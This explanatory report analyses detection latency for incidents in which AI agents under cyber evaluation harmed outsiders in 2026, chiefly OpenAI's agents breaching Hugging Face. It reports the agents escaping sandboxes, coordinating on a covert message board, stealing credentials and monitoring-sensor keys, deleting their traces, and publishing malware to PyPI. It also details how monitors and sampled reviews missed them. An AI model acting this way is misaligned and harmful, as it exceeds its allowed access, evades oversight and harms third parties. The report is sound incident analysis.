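# How quickly AI labs detect harm that agents under evaluation cause to outsiders

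## What is an outward harmful effect, and when does the detection clock start?

AI companies test their models before release, and some of these tests measure how well a model can attack computer systems. In such a test the model works as an agent, using software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step without human input, often for hours. A test in which a model uses tools over many steps to complete a task is called an agentic evaluation, and one agent's attempt at one task is called a run. The lab intends the attacks to hit only simulated targets, but in 2026 several agents broke into real systems belonging to organisations that had never agreed to take part. The labs learned of these break-ins hours, days or months later.

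Detection latency is the time from an agent's first harmful effect on such an outsider to the lab's recognition of it. "Lab" here means whoever runs the test, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as well as developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The published accounts contain several dates that could serve as the starting point, and for one incident the choice changes the latency from nine days to nearly eight weeks.

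### Inside a cyber evaluation

The usual task is a capture-the-flag challenge, a format that human security specialists also train on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the agent receives a fictional scenario and learns that secret information, the flag, is stored on another machine on the network. The agent has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method it can find.

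Other tests vary the pattern. *ExploitGym* (2026) presents a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities, and the agent must turn each vulnerability into a working attack. Irregular, a company that builds evaluations for several labs, describes a longer scenario in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In it, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company access a production database, starting with reconnaissance and ending with attempts to avoid detection.

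All this happens in a sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the agent is meant to stay. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a separate container for each run, with an internal store of software packages so that agents would not need to contact public stores. AISI used virtual machines to keep agents away from the rest of its infrastructure. A sandbox like AISI's protects the lab from the agent, but it protects outsiders only if it also controls egress, the network traffic leaving the environment. AISI's sandbox did not, and its *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet even though none tried to break out of the sandbox. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of this kind of testing, accordingly treats the evaluation environment as part of the security boundary.

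Labs also switch safeguards off for these tests. Publicly sold models come with classifiers, automated filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and leaving them on would mostly test the filters rather than the model. Labs rarely remove every safeguard. The models in Anthropic's July disclosure still had their safety training but lacked the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to released models. A lab that removes those layers to measure a model also loses alerts that would help it detect harm in ordinary use.

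Whether the agent should have internet access is disputed. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Irregular similarly argues that real attackers use the internet and that a scenario without it is less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts AISI's deliberate choice with Anthropic's own incidents, in which the model was told in its prompt that it was offline but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In OpenAI's case, the agents got out by exploiting unknown flaws in the package store. Any outside connection from a supposedly offline test is evidence that something has gone wrong, but when access is open, connections are routine and only what the agent does with them can reveal harm.

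### Grades of outward effect

An outward effect is any change an agent causes to systems, accounts or people outside the evaluation, or any access it gains to them. The table ranks these effects by severity, with examples from 2026. Hugging Face, which appears in the table, is a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless contact | The agent reaches a public page as any visitor could | OpenAI's agents opened an open-source project's public bug tracker |
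| Use of an exposed credential | The agent uses a password or access token that has leaked in public | OpenAI's agents found six leaked tokens of Hugging Face users and created a repository with them |
| Unauthorised access | The agent enters a system without its owner's permission | A research model at Anthropic scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
| Data theft | The agent takes private information | Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, extracted a company's credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data |
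| Malicious software published | The agent releases code that attacks whoever installs it | Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, published a package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran |

Harm begins at the second row. Using a leaked token counts as harm even if it only reads a public file, because the token's owner never lent it out and a token that can read can often write as well, as the repository in the example shows. The line is in much the same place in security practice. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, uses US law's definition of an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security or acceptable-use policies.

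The word "imminently" means that a failed attempt can count as outward harm. In AISI's case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. However, a diagram from AISI's technical paper, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows that a suspicious outsider did run the code, in an isolated environment that the agent could then briefly reach. This report counts such an attempt as outward harm because, once a stranger has been given hostile code, the outcome depends on how careful that stranger is.

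The grades do not have to occur in order. The Mythos 5 incident became harmful at the top grade. The package was public for roughly an hour, and one of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company. The agent used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The registry's security systems removed the package, which prevented new installations but could not undo the earlier ones. The clock also does not reset when an agent stops on its own. Anthropic's research model ended its attack after it identified the target as real in its reasoning, but it was already inside by then.

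### Seven timestamps and three formulas

| Timestamp | Definition |
|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | The agent first reaches a system outside the evaluation that the lab did not mean it to reach |
| First outward harm | The agent first causes an effect above harmless contact |
| First alert | A signal about the activity first reaches someone at the lab |
| Recognition | Someone at the lab concludes that an agent has harmed a third party, or probably has |
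| Containment | The lab has stopped the activity and cut off the access the agent gained |
| Victim notified | The lab's warning reaches the victim |
| Victim's own detection | The victim notices the harm without the lab's help, whether or not it knows who is responsible |

Three differences between these times do most of the work:

- detection latency = recognition − first outward harm
- response time = containment − recognition
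- notification lead = victim's own detection − victim notified

In an invented case, an agent starts a run at hour 0 and at hour 2 finds an internet connection that nobody meant to leave open. At hour 5 it guesses the password of a real company's server and logs in. At hour 9 a network monitor flags unusual outgoing traffic, and an analyst files the alert as a normal part of the test. At hour 23 the company's administrator notices a strange login. At hour 29 a second analyst reads the record of the run and sees that the server is real. By hour 31 the lab has ended the run and wiped the machine that held the password, and at hour 35 its warning reaches the company.

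Detection latency is 29 − 5 = 24 hours, and response time is 31 − 29 = 2 hours. The notification lead is 23 − 35 = −12 hours, which is negative because the company knew first. If its administrator had noticed only at hour 47, the lead would have been +12 hours. The detection latency consists of 4 hours before the alert and 20 hours during which the alert was misfiled, so a faster sensor could have shortened it by at most 4 hours.

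Real incidents fit the scheme less neatly, though AISI's comes closest. The harmful activity began on 25 July 2026, and an alert about unusual outgoing data came on the morning of 28 July. Staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The detection latency was therefore roughly three days, and the response time was under an hour. Quoting only the response time would give too favourable a picture.

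No first alert preceded the findings in Anthropic's July disclosure. Staff reviewed 141,006 old runs after OpenAI's disclosure and had identified three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. The organisations' own detection therefore has no date, and the notification lead is positive but of unknown size. Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, before it had found all three incidents, but halting tests doesn't secure credentials already stolen, which usually only the victim can replace. On the strict definition, containment could therefore hardly have come before the warning.

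Some reports give only the month of an incident and its detection. In a September 2026 follow-up assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which occurred in January and which it had identified in August. Without exact days, the latency could be anywhere from six to eight months.

For ordinary intrusions, security firms publish a related statistic called dwell time, which is the number of days an intruder is in a victim's systems before anyone detects it. Detection latency instead ends when the lab learns of the harm, and the victim may learn of it much sooner or never.

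### Why an alert is not recognition

NIST's guidance distinguishes between events (anything observable on a computer system, such as a login), adverse events, which have negative consequences, and incidents. Nelson and colleagues note that telling whether adverse events amount to an incident often takes further analysis. An attack on the network is at least unusual in most organisations, but in a cyber evaluation the agent is assigned to carry one out.

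Irregular reports that existing tools and most classifiers flag the agents' permitted attacks on simulated targets. The real incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. If every simulation contained an attack and a monitor flagged every such simulation, more than 9,999 of each 10,000 flags would concern permitted behaviour.

OpenAI's record contains an example of this failure. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something inside the research environment was scanning for open network ports. Responders traced the activity to an *ExploitGym* evaluation and saw that agents were using the package store to pass messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert worked and its recipients correctly identified the source, but they did not judge that the behaviour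 called for intervention.

A later alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, led responders to begin stopping the evaluation that day. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence connecting its agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public. By the definition above, recognition occurred on 20 July, because on 19 July OpenAI knew only that its agents were misbehaving inside its own systems.

### Where to start the clock

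With the end fixed at 20 July, OpenAI's chronology still offers at least five starting points.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Days to 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents write to Hugging Face with leaked user tokens | 55 |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and open a public bug tracker | 12 |
| 9 July | An agent runs commands in a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service | 11 |
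| 10 July | An agent confirms that 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials allow writing | 10 |
| 11 July | An agent extracts confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems | 9 |

The clock could start even earlier than the date in the top row, on 13 May, when an agent in a training run used a leaked Hugging Face token to look for a file. Counting from then would make the detection time 68 days.

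A workable rule is to give each third party its own clock, starting at the first effect beyond harmless contact within the incident in question. This rule excludes the bug tracker. The Modal customer's clock starts on 9 July and Hugging Face's on 10 July, a day before the first data theft. The events of May should be recorded as a separate incident with its own latency. OpenAI has no evidence that the writes of 26 May were connected to the July break-in, and they came from an unrelated research workload, so counting them as part of the same incident would overstate its latency. Leaving the May events out would hide that agents were already using strangers' credentials some six weeks before the break-in.

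### The records behind the timestamps

A lab can date these moments only if it kept the evidence. Siddik recommends that evaluators test every egress path before a run, preserve network records and transcripts, and decide in advance who will pause a test, escalate a concern and notify outsiders. Telemetry, the records that systems produce about themselves, comes in three kinds. Network and identity records show which machines connected to which addresses and which accounts signed in where. Decoys such as canary tokens are planted files or credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so any use of one raises an alert. Transcripts contain the agent's actions, its tools' results and its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers.

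## How long did OpenAI take to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face?

At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. This was nine days after one of the company's agents confirmed that it could write to Hugging Face with strangers' credentials, and almost six days after Hugging Face shut the last agents out. The alert did not concern Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, when it contacted Hugging Face about some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

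Most of the exact times come from the chronology in OpenAI's technical report, and two other accounts can be used to check some of them. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, covers the victim's side. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises for six days, but their agreed scope covered events only up to 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation. OpenAI is therefore almost the only source for the events of 19 and 20 July.

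### From the restart to the lockout

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after pausing some of them to repair Artifactory, the package store where agents downloaded software. The new experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. Those that Wijk and colleagues studied began running at about 21:00 UTC, and agents reached the public internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

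OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, however, one agent found a way to leave messages in the package store, and others soon replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead, and thought that material on Hugging Face might help.

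The attack moved fast because agents posted the working credentials and software flaws they found to the board, and agents in other runs used them. After one agent confirmed on 11 July that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

The agents took the first confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 that morning, a Saturday. At 16:07 they ran their own commands on one of its servers. By 22:43 they had used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several internal clusters (groups of machines that run the platform), according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a detailed summary of Hugging Face's account. On Sunday they copied a private file of 731 MB, and early on Monday they downloaded source code. In all, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers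 and took four private code repositories.

The attack had weakened considerably before OpenAI knew about it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process killed them, partly because so many ended at once. This was probably not a response to the attack, since OpenAI's chronology lists no alert between the early July repairs and 19 July. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday 13 July. It also contacted Modal, the cloud service where the agents had taken over a customer's application and used it as their base. According to noze's summary, the last recorded action came at 14:14 that day.

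### Measuring the delay

OpenAI's timestamps are precise enough to measure the delay up to the alert almost to the minute.

| Starting event (2026, UTC) | Time to the alert of 19 July, 12:03 |
|---|---|
| 26 May, 20:04: agents first write to Hugging Face with a leaked token | about 54 days |
| 8 July, 00:06: agents reach the internet | 11 days 12 hours |
| 9 July, 08:30: agents run code in the Modal customer's application | 10 days 3.5 hours |
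| 9 July, 18:59: agents upload files to a stranger's account at another storage service | 9 days 17 hours |
| 10 July, 09:41: an agent posts 14 working Hugging Face tokens to the board | 9 days 2 hours |
| 11 July, 04:38: a Hugging Face server discloses confidential data | 8 days 7 hours |

9 July at 08:30 best fits the definition of first outward harm for the July incident as a whole, because the internet access on 8 July harmed nobody.

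For Hugging Face, the delay starts at 09:41 on 10 July, by which time an agent had checked that the leaked tokens worked and passed them on. Counting only intrusions into Hugging Face's servers, and not misuse of its users' accounts, would move the start to 11 July and shorten the delay by 19 hours.

OpenAI did not recognize the attack until 20 July, at an hour it does not give, which adds between 12 and 36 hours to these intervals. The detection latency was therefore between 9 days 14 hours and 10 days 14 hours for Hugging Face, and about a day longer for the Modal customer.

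### From the alert to the stop

The 19 July alert concerned requests to OpenAI's identity systems, which control what each account may do. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure made the requests through roles belonging to the package store. OpenAI states that this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. However, agents involved in that earlier attack had left key material in a readable part of the package store, and on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found it and used it to regain administrator access.

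Responders began stopping the *ExploitGym* runs at 17:37, which was 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. The agents did much of their most serious work inside OpenAI in that interval:

- By 14:43 they had stolen credentials and read 956 secrets from the company's cloud-based secrets store. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.
- At 15:59 they broke out of a container, the walled-off environment in which a program runs, and took full control of the machine underneath.
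- Soon after 16:35 they gained access to a copy of a machine's disk, on the second attempt.
- At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account in the package store.
- By 17:00 an agent had taken over connections that other agents were using to reach an evaluation challenge.
- At 17:11 agents deleted containers and disks that they had created.
- At 17:34 an agent solved the challenge it had been working on, three minutes before the shutdown began.

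At some point that day, the agents also created public entry points that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet.

OpenAI has not explained how the five and a half hours divide between waiting for someone to look at the alert, identifying the evaluation responsible and deciding to stop it. The chronology records only that staff "later correlated" the alert to *ExploitGym*. The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the recorded time of the theft of the secrets, so a faster decision might have prevented the theft, but better sensors would not have. Nine days later, AISI ended all its runs within an hour of its own alert, though it did not first have to find out which of many research workloads was responsible.

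Stopping the runs did not remove the agents' access. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six containers that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. The account created at 16:48 lasted until 00:55, a little over eight hours. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack. It then found another copy in light use and shut that down on 29 July.

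### How the credentials matched

The agents had kept tools and stolen data in the storage account they started using on 9 July. OpenAI's responders preserved its files and found Hugging Face credentials among them on 20 July. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It had also seen the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation.

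The discovery depended on several things outside OpenAI's monitoring. The agents left stolen credentials where responders could find them, they went on to attack OpenAI itself, and Hugging Face had investigated well enough to recognise the match. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate on 19 July. Hugging Face might still have traced the address to OpenAI, but then the victim would have made the discovery instead of the lab.

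OpenAI could have asked earlier whether its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI already knew that agents in its cyber evaluations had taken over the package store earlier that month, but it apparently didn't connect this with the announcement for another three days.

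### Warnings in May, June and early July

The first known observation by staff was in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board in the package store and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Agents had already written their first file to the store on 20 April and their first message, a request for a missing file, on 12 May.

The team made its observation at about the time other agents were using leaked tokens to write to Hugging Face, on 26 May. OpenAI does not say whether the team saw those writes, which came from a different workload, or whom the team informed. The detection delay for the May incident is therefore very uncertain. It could be close to zero if the team noticed the writes. If OpenAI found them only after the July alert, the delay was at least 54 days and at most 92, because the technical report came out on 26 August.

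The attack was further along by the time of the port-scan alert on 27 June. At 20:15 on 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the package store. Within 22 minutes they had set up two administrator accounts, and before midnight they had begun installing their own software. Responders traced the scan to *ExploitGym* after all this had happened, but OpenAI reports finding evidence of it only in July. The on-call staff let the run continue, and by 29 June agents could execute code inside the store. Stopping the run on 27 June would have ended it 12 days before the agents first harmed the Modal customer.

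The agents' heavy use crashed the store late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and the agents' software. They took the store offline, revoked credentials and had a replacement running at 01:16 on 6 July. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. This was a quick and fairly thorough response to one compromised server.

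Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The replacement kept agents off the internet for 47 hours. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, but agents were on the internet just after midnight on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

The repairs had removed particular flaws and erased the old messages, but had not changed the model. OpenAI notes that the agents that built the new board had been trained while an earlier board and internet access were available. It later reviewed one training run and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply during training. The agents that encountered the repaired store on 7 July had probably learned to look for shared services and use them to communicate,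 so blocking one method was unlikely to stop them for long.

### Why the runs continued

The on-call advice of 27 June is partly understandable, because agents in a cyber evaluation are assigned to attack. But according to Wijk and colleagues, each agent in the July versions of these tasks was told to use one specified vulnerability against its assigned target. Those instructions did not include passing notes to other agents or moving through a shared server. If the June instructions were similar, the responders already had enough information to conclude that the agents were outside their task, even without knowing whether anyone outside OpenAI had been harmed.

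Responsibility was also scattered among an unnamed team that made the May observation, on-call staff who handled the June alert and incident responders who dealt with the July outage. OpenAI says that strange agent behaviour does not always fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that judging it can require people from alignment, safety, security and model training. It now plans to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, name the teams that must take part and settle who may pause an evaluation. It has also set time targets for responding to alerts. These plans suggest that in June nobody had a clear duty to treat such behaviour as an incident, and perhaps that it was unclear who could stop a run.

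The most damaging gap in knowledge was between responders and their leaders. OpenAI writes that during the repairs of 5 and 6 July, neither the message board nor the importance of the agents' communication was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet on-call responders had identified the board eight days earlier. With that knowledge, the leaders could have seen the outage as the work of many agents sharing what they learned, rather than just a hacked server to patch, and might have asked whether repairing the server was enough.

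Horatau (2026), a security engineer, argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that nothing about the incident was especially new. He sees it as a major failure of ordinary security operations, because OpenAI isolated its agents from one another but gave them all access to a shared component with a network connection. His criticism also applies to the repairs, since the replacement store was still a shared service that the agents could reach. OpenAI removed it from that research environment only after 20 July.

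He is right that an administrator-level takeover is an incident whatever caused it, and OpenAI treated the one it found in July that way. The conventional view explains the restart less well. After a human intrusion, a company that has fixed the vulnerability and revoked the credentials doesn't usually let the intruder back in two days later. OpenAI did so deliberately because it was testing the agents.

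Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. It failed to act on the June alert and, as far as the published facts show, on the May observation. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and claims that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have paged staff more than a day before the breach.

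Weekend and holiday staffing may also have contributed to the delay. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, and the outage happened on a US public holiday. OpenAI does not mention staffing, and three dates are weak evidence, but it would be useful to know who was on duty on those days and whether they had the authority to end an evaluation.

### How Hugging Face found the intruders

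The weekend seems to have mattered more at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the announcement of 16 July, describes agents spreading through several internal clusters over a weekend and says the company detected them "earlier this week". Taken literally, that means Monday 13 July, because the agents' last action came at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face would then have noticed them between 43 and 58 hours after its server first disclosed confidential data.

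The attack was detected by a system that uses language models to try to separate real threats from routine noise in security telemetry. Several signals, taken together, pointed to a break-in. According to noze's later summary of the July timeline, several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face's systems did not raise the severity of the alerts as they should have. Nobody combined the signals while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the signals late.

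One of the repairs listed on 16 July was a change to alerting, so that a serious signal now reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week". The wording implies that alerts had previously taken longer, at least on weekends, but the announcement does not specify how many hours were lost. Eighteen hours passed between the first disclosure of data on Saturday morning and the agents becoming administrators of several clusters. A responder who received a useful alert early in that period could have cut the agents off while they could read files but not run commands. It is unclear whether such an alert was possible that early, because the published details do not include the times of the signals.

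There are also hints that Hugging Face interfered with the agents before it locked them out. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an agent that rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Automatic controls could explain those closures. Wijk and colleagues found that on 10 July Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. Such a block stops a request without alerting anyone to an attack, but it means that a trace pointing towards OpenAI existed ten days before the two companies compared notes.

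After learning of the intrusion, Hugging Face used language models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's material from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would normally take days. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the agents had encoded their traffic, noze reports.

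Hugging Face took about two days to notice the intrusion, and OpenAI took more than nine to learn what its own agents had done. The notification lead was about minus seven days. Detection was easier for OpenAI in one respect, because it had the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, from the start. By the time OpenAI's warning arrived, Hugging Face had removed the agents, replaced the credentials, told the public and reported the attack to law enforcement, all without knowing who was responsible.

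### Where the accounts disagree

The earliest reports understated the attack's size and length. Breached.Company (2026) later corrected its July coverage, which had described a single agent working over one weekend. The agents spent roughly a weekend inside Hugging Face, but the whole campaign lasted four and a half days. Hugging Face counts about 17,600 actions, starting at 02:28 on 9 July. Its record begins before the agents entered its systems because it draws on logs from the outside machine they used as a base, according to a passage quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

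Some news reports confused the campaign with the intrusion. Fortune (2026) dated the hack of Hugging Face to 9 July, when the agents were breaking into the application on Modal. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) put an agent inside Hugging Face for two and a half days before the attack, but in Hugging Face's account the attack took place during those two and a half days. The newspaper's version implies that Hugging Face overlooked a quiet intruder for days before any damage began, which would be a different and worse failure of detection.

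OpenAI and Hugging Face also disagree about when the first harm occurred. According to noze's summary, agents were running commands with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI says the first code ran at 08:30 and agents gained full control at 11:34. The earlier time is plausible because Hugging Face had logs from the machine itself, and OpenAI's own chronology shows that instructions for the break-in were circulating on the message board at 03:32. Using the earlier time would add about four and a half hours to the detection time for the Modal customer.

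Accounts of the response also differ on smaller points. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, but according to its chronology, responders stopped runs on the evening of 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the company's customer enquiry to 16 July instead of 17 July. The final report also changes the account of early July. Axios had reported that the outage prompted an internal investigation into the compromised store, but OpenAI later disclosed that its responders had looked into the same evaluation eight days earlier and let it run.

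## How were the other incidents of 2026 discovered?

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own test records two days later, and by 24 July it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April, that nobody at the company had known about. On 28 July a security alert exposed an attack by agents at AISI. Over the next two months, OpenAI, Meta and Google confirmed break-ins that had occurred during tests run by an outside company.

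The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns companies' lawyers against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as one kind of failure, because each calls for a different remedy. The cases also differ in what the lab could have noticed. OpenAI's agents had to break through a closed boundary, which set off alerts before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's agents didn't have to break through anything because someone had left a connection open by mistake, so the only early sign was the outside traffic. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, so outside traffic was not a warning sign there.

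### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

Anthropic took two days to find the three incidents among the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, so the difficulty of the search doesn't explain a delay of months. Anthropic already had the transcripts and could have run much the same search in May, but it had no particular reason to until OpenAI's announcement.

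Anthropic has given only rough dates for the break-ins, so the latencies are ranges. For an incident in April, the delay until 24 July was between 85 and 114 days. For the one involving Mythos 5, it was probably at least 24 days, because Anthropic says it runs these evaluations before releasing a model, and Mythos 5 came out in June. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a study by AISI staff (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), gives that release date. The internal research model could have attacked at any time between April and 23 July, when Anthropic halted its cyber tests, so the latency there could be anywhere from a day to nearly four months.

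The transcripts contained plain evidence of what had happened. In the incident involving Opus 4.7, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website, and four runs attacked the real company. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on, so anyone who had read one of these transcripts to the end would probably have seen the problem. Anthropic added in its September assessment that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which made the damage worse than it had first reported.

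Nothing in routine monitoring prompted anyone to read the transcripts of these incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially third-party ones. It watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic does not give the size of the sample, but sampling is poorly suited to catching events this rare. Six of the 141,006 runs contained a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. If an incident were confined to a single run, a 10% sample would have a 90% chance of missing it.

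Anthropic sent the warnings on 27 July, three days after staff identified the last of the incidents. Staff presumably spent some of that time confirming the facts and finding out who owned the systems. By September Anthropic had also notified the organisation it could not reach at first.

### The malicious Python package

In the Mythos 5 incident, an outside party reacted long before Anthropic did. A document in the fictional scenario told new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the fictional company's systems would install it. Opening a PyPI account required an email address, and Mythos 5 went to great lengths to get one, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

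PyPI's security systems removed the package about an hour later, but 15 real systems had already run it. One victim was a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

Anthropic probably took more than three weeks to notice the package that PyPI had removed in an hour. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because PyPI only had to judge whether the code was dangerous, not find out who had written it or whom it had already harmed. But Anthropic had much more evidence. Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and when strangers' machines began installing the package, it treated them as scripted parts of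 the exercise. The package's removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which contacted PyPI only after its own review.

The models' explanations also misled the people who first read them. In July, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that conclusion in September, when a closer analysis led it to judge that the models' reasoning had been biased towards seeing a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic's later tests confirmed that automated monitors can make the same mistake when they read an agent's reasoning.

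### The incident that the first search missed

The set of 141,006 runs was incomplete. Anthropic had a great many transcripts and wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it used an AI agent to do the search. The agent missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. When they scanned the missing transcripts, they found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January.

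Anthropic's mistake was therefore in choosing which transcripts to scan. A better reader would not have helped, because it would not have been given the relevant transcripts. Detection took between 182 and 242 days, the longest of any incident with known dates, and would have taken longer if METR had not asked for the records.

An alert for an agent's failed attempts to stop its task might have revealed the January incident much earlier, while the run was still going. According to Anthropic, the model attacked outsiders after it had been unable to abort its task. The people running a test would want to know about that malfunction even if the agent never touched an outside system. The seven runs behind the four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have left time to intervene.

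After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. It included many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, as well as training environments and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. The search had two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total.
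2. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts for harmful behaviour.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is decent evidence that Anthropic's records contain no large undiscovered group of such break-ins. However, finding the known incidents again is a limited test of the search, because there were only four, they all came from environments built by one company, and the people who designed the search already knew about them.

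The result also does not rule out milder cases. In October, Anthropic described other activity by its agents on outside websites. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a log of such incidents, quotes a New York Times report that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department did not process them.

METR may be able to narrow the date ranges. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is also giving METR its transcripts for an independent review.

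### One testing company, four labs

Irregular built the environments in which nine incidents at four labs took place: all four of Anthropic's, three involving Google's Gemini, one involving an OpenAI model and one involving a Meta model. OpenAI disclosed its case in early August. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. This closely resembles Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, and the two labs may have been using the same scenario.

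Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August, after the news site The Information reported it. According to Reuters' *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said its model, Muse Spark 1.1, had exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service. The company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

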